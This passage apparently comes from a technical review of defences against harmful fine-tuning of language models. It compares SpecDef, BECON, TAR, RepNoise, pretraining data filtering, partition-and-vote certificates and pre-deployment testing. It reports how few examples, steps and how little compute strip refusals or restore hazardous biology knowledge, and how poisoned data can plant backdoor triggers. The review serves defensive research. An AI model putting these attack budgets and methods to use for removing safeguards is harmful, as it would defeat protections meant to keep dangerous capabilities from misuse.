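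The resources needed to undo SpecDef were measured on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Without SpecDef, fewer than ten steps of harmful training removed the model's refusals. With SpecDef applied to every layer, undoing the defence took about four times as many parameters at a multiplier of 100,000, six times as many at one million and ten times as many at ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

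This would stop someone who runs ordinary fine-tuning code and doesn't understand why it fails. It would hardly trouble a well-equipped group.

### Plateau regions

High curvature can even help an attacker. With Muon, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the structure of each weight matrix, a multiplier of 1,000 reduced the average number of steps to relearn WMDP-Bio from 316 to 140 at one learning rate. The runs varied widely, but Rosati and colleagues expected some acceleration because steeper directions also produce larger gradients, which speed up learning if training stays stable.

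Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the usual argument from the condition number relies on an upper bound on the number of training steps. Raising the condition number raises this bound, but training may still finish much sooner. Their defence is designed to address this weakness.

The loss that remains after a given number of training steps has a lower bound, which depends on the condition number and on the size of the gradients along the way. To slow harmful training reliably, the released model must both have a high condition number and sit on a plateau, where the gradient of the harmful loss is small.

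A small gradient usually suggests that training is almost finished, which would be the worst possible place to start. Their assumptions show how a plateau can be different. If the curvature is at least σ in every direction, then

½ ‖gradient‖² ≥ σ × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

If the harmful loss is 6.9 nats above its minimum and the gradient has length 0.01, the inequality holds only if σ is below about 0.000007. A plateau far from the harmful solution must therefore be extremely flat in some direction, which also makes the condition number large.

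In the earlier logistic example, the slope of the attacker's loss with respect to θ is p, the probability of refusal, so the loss is near its steepest when the model refuses 99.9% of the time. More refusal training raises p, so it can't create a plateau there. The defence has to make θ respond weakly to changes in the underlying weights.

BECON takes one small step in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest, and a plateau term penalises the model for any resulting reduction in that loss. Further curvature terms increase the condition number. In a test with a simulated fine-tuning service, where a fifth of the customer's data was harmful, 23.9% of the replies from an ordinary safety-trained model were harmful. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

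For open weights, Nguyen and colleagues attacked versions of Llama-2-7B with purely harmful data and recorded the share of harmful replies. These results are for different numbers of passes through the data:

| Passes | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

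BECON was clearly the best for up to ten passes, and RepNoise was the best for 20 and 50. After 100 passes, the methods differed little. Raising the learning rate had the same effect as training longer. With only five passes, the share of harmful replies with BECON rose from 1.0% at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 47.9% at 0.0001.

Nguyen and colleagues state that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Their theory predicts this, since the lower bound shrinks as the attacker takes more or larger steps. The theory also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and full-batch gradient descent, neither of which holds when fine-tuning a language model, so it can't guarantee resistance for a specific number of steps. The defence also makes the model somewhat less capable, with accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, falling from 76.3% to 71.7%.

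### How much harmful data an attacker needs

An attacker may need only ten examples to remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on that many was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most harmful requests. Almost anyone can write ten examples, so a defence that relies on attackers lacking data does little to protect refusals.

Suppressed knowledge also comes back quickly. Nguyen and colleagues applied a standard unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter model and lowered its accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 26%, about the level of guessing. After training on 60 relevant samples, its accuracy rose to 63%. With BECON added, accuracy after the same attack was 36%. In Rosati and colleagues' test, the 66 steps that defeated TAR used about 400 questions, fewer than half of those available.

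*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why these attacks need so few resources. It argues that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, as a stretched spring returns to its old length, and calls this tendency elasticity.

Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text, which is reasonable because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. The model learns from a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small safety dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the others less well, but the loss on D₂ grows faster by a factor of roughly

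|D₁| / |D₂|

If pretraining used a billion documents and safety training 10,000, safety would deteriorate about 100,000 times as fast, up to a constant.

The theorem is a weak basis for predicting the compute, data and training steps an attacker needs. It assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, while an attacker fine-tunes after the other training is over. In the linear theory of forgetting, training in sequence causes the forgetting. The theorem also assumes a particular distribution of responses in the data, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

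Their experiments are more informative. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster during the unsafe training and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off, and it was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

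Ordinary learning could explain part of this. A model that imitates unsafe examples will become less safe and then level off, whether or not it is returning to an earlier state, and Ji and colleagues measured safety but not how close the model had come to its pretrained behaviour. Ordinary learning less easily explains why the models with more safety training ended up less safe. If that result holds more generally, a developer can't increase the amount of data an attacker needs just by adding more refusals.

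### Removing the knowledge before pretraining

If an attacker only restores something the model learned in pretraining, a developer could leave it out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology texts related to weapons, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a second version, they used a classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. The filtering used less than 1% of the total compute.

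On a version of WMDP-Bio without easily guessed questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7%, while general abilities were unaffected. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on scientific papers about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

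Rosati and colleagues' result from attacking the strongly filtered model looks very different from O'Brien and colleagues'. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model did not pass 60% in all 510 steps, but at 0.00003 it did so after about 126. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself.

The second attack may have partly taught the model how to take the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions. Their unfiltered model scored only about 53%, so a filtered model that scores 62% after 126 steps has done more than recover what the filter removed. Some of the improvement could be real biology knowledge, but the experiment can't separate that from test-taking tricks. Either way, the 10,000-step figure doesn't hold for every dataset.

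Data may be the largest expense for an attacker who needs to teach a model knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they estimate that good training data for such an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it does.

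Filtering training data does much less to protect refusals. A model needs no rare facts to stop refusing, whereas explaining a laboratory method requires precise facts that appear in a small share of its training documents. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

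A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions with a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. However, an attacker must already have the passage to supply it, and could read it without the model.

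### Converting steps and data into compute

Compute allows a rough comparison between attacks with different models and settings. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to calculate the output and four to calculate the gradient:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters for 100 steps, using 16 sequences of 512 tokens in each step. That makes 819,200 tokens and takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. If the developer pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 18 million times as many.

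O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion operations per second on each of their H100 processors during pretraining. At that speed, one processor would need about 70 seconds for the attack and about 41 years for pretraining. Fine-tuning usually runs less efficiently, but a few more minutes would make no difference to an attacker.

When the attack and the pretraining involve the same model, the number of parameters cancels out, so the attack's share of pretraining compute is the number of attack tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The filtered models withstood 305 million attack tokens, a share of about 0.055%. This share is relatively high partly because their pretraining was short. If a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens withstood the same attack, the share would be 0.002%.

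A filtered model's resistance is still low in absolute terms. The longest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran each took about 17 hours on two processors. To make an attacker use even 1% of the compute needed to pretrain on 15 trillion tokens, a model would have to withstand 150 billion tokens of harmful training, about 490 times as many as they tested.

The attacker's total compute should include failed attempts, but these add little when each attempt uses little compute. Trying five learning rates takes at most five times as much compute as the longest run. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to continue for several thousand more at very little extra cost.

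## Writing a guarantee that holds against a hostile fine-tuner

A measured resistance, such as 66 steps or 305 million tokens, describes attacks that somebody has tried. A guarantee extends to untried attacks, so it must state which ones it covers. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites safe ratings as an example. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

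### Six parts of a guarantee

A comparable rating for a language model has six parts: the protected behaviour and its test, the allowed datasets, the allowed training procedures, the attacker budget B, the failure threshold φ and the confidence 1 − δ. If h is the test result, the guarantee is that for every allowed dataset D and procedure A with cost(D, A) ≤ B,

h(A(θ_safe, D)) ≤ φ, with confidence 1 − δ

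The harmfulness measure, threshold and step budget come from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Part | Hosted service, hostile customer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Protected behaviour and test | Refusal in ten categories of harm, tested on secret random samples of requests | The same |
| Allowed datasets | Any, including data that contradict the refusals | Any |
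| Allowed training procedures | Only the provider's own | Any optimizer, loss, learning rate and schedule |
| Attacker budget | Five jobs in a row, with 10,000 examples each | 10²⁰ operations in total, including failed runs |
| Failure threshold | The model answers more than 2% of requests in any category | The model answers more than 10% in any category and keeps at least 90% of its general ability |
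| Confidence | 99.9% for each model served | Whatever the proof's assumptions deserve |

For a model with 8 billion parameters, 10²⁰ operations are enough to train on about 2.1 billion tokens. This takes roughly 50 hours on one H100 processor at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured. The budget includes failed runs because training involves chance. An attack that works in one run out of five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

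A guarantee against fine-tuning does not cover changes made without fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both document this gap.

### A hard limit on the parameters

In the hosted case, a provider who limits how far the parameters can drift still needs to know how steeply safety can fall within that limit. Chen, Shen and colleagues assume a bound on that slope but don't compute it.

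*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives a similar bound for the share of unsafe replies, which is closer to what a provider tests than the safety loss is. It considers anchored training, which pulls the parameters part of the way back to their starting point at every step. If α is the learning rate, Γ the greatest length of an update direction and q the share of the displacement that remains after each pull, then after T steps the parameters have moved by at most

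αΓ (1 − |q|^T) / (1 − |q|)

With αΓ = 0.001 and q = 0.99, the weights can never move more than 0.1 from their starting values, however long training lasts. The share of unsafe replies can therefore rise by at most 0.1L, where L is the most that share can change per unit of distance.

The paper estimates neither L nor Γ and warns that the bound is not a safety certificate. When a model always outputs its most likely next token, a tiny change in the parameters can replace one token with another, so there may be no finite L. With random sampling, the share of unsafe outputs changes smoothly, but L can still be large.

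Multiplying together the most that each later layer can stretch a change gives an upper bound on a network's sensitivity. If each of 32 layers can at most double a change, the bound is about 4.3 billion, even if no actual change is doubled in every layer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) criticises an earlier bound of this kind as far less precise than its own formula for the smallest weight change that alters a prediction. A provider would still need a constant for refusals that holds for every weight change within the limit. The random-noise method of Chen, Wei and colleagues supplies a known constant, but its guarantee covered less than one ordinary training step.

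A hard limit would therefore give the broadest guarantee of the three hosted routes, if anyone could calculate a useful L. But honest customers' models would have to stay within the same limit.

### Partition and vote

Certified poisoning defences limit the number of bad training examples instead of the distance. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k partitions, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. A hash function assigns each example to a partition using only that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one partition and at most one vote.

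Suppose 80 of 100 models vote to refuse a request and 20 vote to answer it. Each bad example can turn one refusal into an answer, which reduces the lead of 60 by two. After 30 bad examples the vote is tied, and a rule that settles ties in favour of refusal preserves the result. The refusal is therefore certified against 30 additions or removals, whatever the examples contain. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

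Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. Harder tasks need more data for each model, which leaves fewer models to vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this limit applies to every defence. If accurate prediction needs at least n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

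The certificate suits a provider who collects data from many people, most of them honest. It works poorly against a hostile customer, who writes the whole dataset and can put harmful examples in every partition. If 10,000 examples are split among 100 models, 51 well-placed harmful ones are enough to void any certificate, even if the rest are harmless. The method's assumption that a single bad example can completely control a model is pessimistic, but ten examples did break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

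The certificate also uses the wrong baseline for this purpose. It guarantees that the vote matches what it would have been after training on the clean data, not that it matches the safe model's answer. If training on harmless maths problems has already weakened the refusals, the certificate preserves the weakened behaviour.

#### From labels to text

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the method to language models. Voting on whole replies is difficult because changing one token affects all the later ones, and there are so many possible replies that the votes are spread across many of them. They therefore have the models vote on one token at a time, or on short phrases. They also certify how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the model produce a particular harmful token, which is more useful than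 certifying that the reply stays the same.

The largest test split 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the group choose a wrong tool. The group picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel could bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but the extra processors would cost money.

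The certificates for safety training are weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models on people's preferences between replies, so no certificate could cover many more than ten poisoned examples. With nine poisoned examples, they could rule out the first token of a given unsafe reply for 26% to 55% of test prompts, depending on the model.

A collective certificate raises those figures to 93–99%. It uses the fact that an attacker must affect every prompt with the same poisoned dataset. But as printed, its optimization problem lets poison change only the copies that already vote for the harmful token, and an attacker needs to change the others. This may be a misprint, but the individual figures are safer to rely on.

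In practice, voting also helps beyond the certified range. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an attack that plants a chosen name in the model's replies. Where the attack worked best on a single model, voting reduced its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of poisoned data on a single training run, so it doesn't need many copies. Its certificates are sound, but it may fail to certify some robust models. It still requires a limit on the poison, which a provider can't assume when one customer supplies all the data.

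### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model, as Microsoft does before deployment, requires no assumptions about the data or the training, and simple statistics can turn the results into a guarantee.

Suppose the provider draws 342 requests at random in each category and rejects the model after a single harmful answer. A model that answers 2% of requests in some category would pass with probability at most 0.98³⁴², or 0.1%. The test meets the confidence level in the table but is almost useless, because a good model that answers 0.5% of requests would also fail nearly every time.

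A larger sample solves this. With 2,000 requests per category and up to 21 harmful answers allowed, the 2% model passes less than one time in 1,000 and the 0.5% model about 99% of the time. Testing ten categories then requires 20,000 replies. If each reply has 500 tokens and both the tested model and the judge have 8 billion parameters, the test takes roughly as much compute as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of the same length for three epochs. The provider must also correct for the judge's mistakes, since a judge that misses a tenth of the harmful answers makes a 2% rate look like 1.8%.

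A hostile customer can try again, but gains little by doing so if the provider draws new secret requests each time. A customer who submitted 1,000 models with a rate of exactly 2% would have about an even chance of getting one through. With a rate of 5%, they would have practically no chance in 1,000 attempts.

The test's main weakness is that it measures an average over the requests the provider samples. An attacker can use training data to plant a backdoor, which makes a model comply only when a request contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If one sampled request in a million contained the trigger, a test with 20,000 requests would have a 2% chance of including it. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), partition and vote protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned data. But that protection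 again requires a limit on the number of poisoned examples.

Testing single requests also leaves out longer conversations. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least 98%, whatever came before, a ten-turn conversation is safe with a probability of at least 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this multiplication by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 for five turns. Its certified values were still 0.19 to 0.30 below the safety measured under the strongest attack tested. A stronger attack may exist, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the certificates underestimate worst-case safety.

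Of the three hosted routes, only the test can cover an entirely hostile dataset at a cost providers can afford today. It guarantees only a low rate of harmful answers to requests like those in the sample, not that the model will refuse every harmful request.

### Training against a simulated attacker

A developer who releases a model's weights can test the model before release but not after somebody has fine-tuned it. Tamirisa and colleagues try to prepare the model to withstand fine-tuning by attacking it during training. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, that safeguard pushes the model's internal state towards random values when it processes hazardous text.

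TAR then runs two nested loops. The inner loop takes the current model and fine-tunes it as an attacker would, for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how well the safeguard survived and adjusts the original model so that the next attack will do less damage. For hazardous knowledge, TAR repeats this 750 times. It minimises

λ_TR · (mean over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

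L_TR is high when the attack has succeeded. L_retain is high when the model predicts harmless text badly or its internal state on that text has changed.

Calculating exactly how the starting parameters affect the result of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed change to the parameters, so it can apply the attacked model's gradient directly to the original parameters. This ignores how a different starting point would alter the change the attack makes.

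The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for a high prediction error after the attack, the error was high for the first few attack steps and then fell quickly. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many tokens. The simulated attacker then failed throughout the 64 steps.

The training attacks are much shorter than the 500-step attacks in TAR's threat model, so resistance at 500 steps depends on generalisation. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less robust against parameter-efficient attacks such as LoRA. They suggest that further training could repair such weaknesses, and show that they can repair particular ones. But each repair only adds another attack to the average over training attacks, and gives no guarantee against attacks that are still missing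 from it.

Testing more attacks doesn't supply that limit either. Suppose a model withstood 26 attacks drawn at random from a large collection. We could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 11% of the attacks in the collection succeed. If the true share were just under 11%, an attacker who tried 40 randomly chosen attacks from the collection would still succeed at least once 99% of the time. Attackers can also use attacks from outside the collection.

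### What other teams found

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They reran three of the paper's attacks on its published biology model, five times each with different random seeds. The paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third restored accuracy on hazardous questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model.

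Some attacks had failed because the first few training steps produced extremely large gradients, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Small changes to ordinary training settings prevented this, and the attacks then succeeded consistently. The defence had depended on training settings that the attacker controls.

The defended model had also lost much of its usefulness. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also complied with more of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, one of the safety tests, with the share rising from 4.3% to 18.8%. Qi and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, which would mean that training to protect one behaviour damaged another.

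RepNoise had a similar problem. Its original code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, which removed all randomness from the attack. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of the learning rates produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

*TamperBench* searched more widely, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, and counted only attacks that reduced general ability by at most 10%. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied. All 21 models, including five with added defences, reached at least 0.74 under some attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it also cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 45% to 18% before any attack.

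The benchmark also suggests that a narrower guarantee might hold. Against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of the defence Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every tuned defence still scored 0.82 or higher. A developer could reasonably say that Booster protects some careless users of that model, provided the developer also states the step limit and the share of harmful data.

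These failures fit a pattern that Casper and colleagues found in a 2025 review, cited in *TamperBench*. Research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but tests by other teams support only several hundred.

### What a hardness-based guarantee would need

Cryptographers use reductions to cover attacks they haven't thought of. They prove that anyone who breaks a scheme within a certain budget could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe requires more than that budget. For open weights, the proof would have to show how to turn every fine-tuning run that restores harmful behaviour within budget B into a solution to such a problem. It would also have to cover approximate success, because an attacker needs only a model that works well enough, not an exact copy of the undefended one.

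Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo curvature-based defences with effort that grows only linearly with model size, and they name cryptographic methods and changes to the architecture as promising directions. Multiplying the attacker's effort by a fixed factor gives much weaker protection than a cryptographic reduction normally does, where a small effort by the defender forces an enormous one on the attacker.

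Some proposals rely on a secret. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes concentrating what a model learns in a sparse part of its network and keeping the map of that part private. Anyone who fine-tunes the released weights without the map changes the wrong parameters and gains little. The paper's analysis bounds the gains from gradient-based fine-tuning, but a hardness guarantee would also require a proof that an attacker can't recover the map, or succeed without it, within the budget. The method also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, so it would suit only developers who don't want others to adapt their model.

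Removing the harmful information from a model doesn't provide the missing proof. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that two models can contain the same amount of information about a harmful task and still relearn it at very different speeds. A small example shows how. Suppose a model's output is u·v·x and v is zero, so that it outputs zero for every input and contains no information about the correct answer. The attacker trains only v, to make the output 1 when x is 1, with a squared-error loss of ½(uv − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.01. After one step, the output is

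0.01 · u²

If u is 10, the output is exactly 1 and the attack is finished, but if u is 0.1, the output is only 0.0001. Before the attack, both models have the same score on a measure of information.

The same objection applies to filtered training data. Filtering may make recovery slow in practice, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues on some datasets, but it doesn't prove that recovery must be slow. A certificate has to limit how the parameters can change during an attack.

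### The ceiling on any open-weight guarantee

Like measured resistance, even a perfect proof about the released weights would have a ceiling, because an attacker can train a new model from scratch or use someone else's unprotected one. An attacker can also distil the protected model's answers to harmless requests into a different model. The new model can acquire many of the old one's abilities without its safeguard, and a few harmful examples would then remove any refusals it had picked up. The budget in a guarantee for refusals therefore can't exceed

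min(cost of training from scratch, cost of distillation, cost of using another model)

Suppose, again with an invented number, that 150 billion tokens were enough to distil an 8-billion-parameter model into another of the same size. Generating the tokens and training on them would take about 10²² operations. Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 70 times as many operations. The table's budget of 10²⁰ operations is below both.

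The ceiling is higher for knowledge that the protected model lacks, because distillation can't copy it. Reaching the ceiling will also become cheaper over time. Since nobody can recall released weights, a budget needs an expiry date if it is stated in dollars or hours, but not if it is stated in operations.

A developer who can't guarantee resistance can still claim that the model adds little to what an attacker could already do, even after losing all its safeguards. To support that claim, the developer has to remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were testing this comprehensively. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is an exception.
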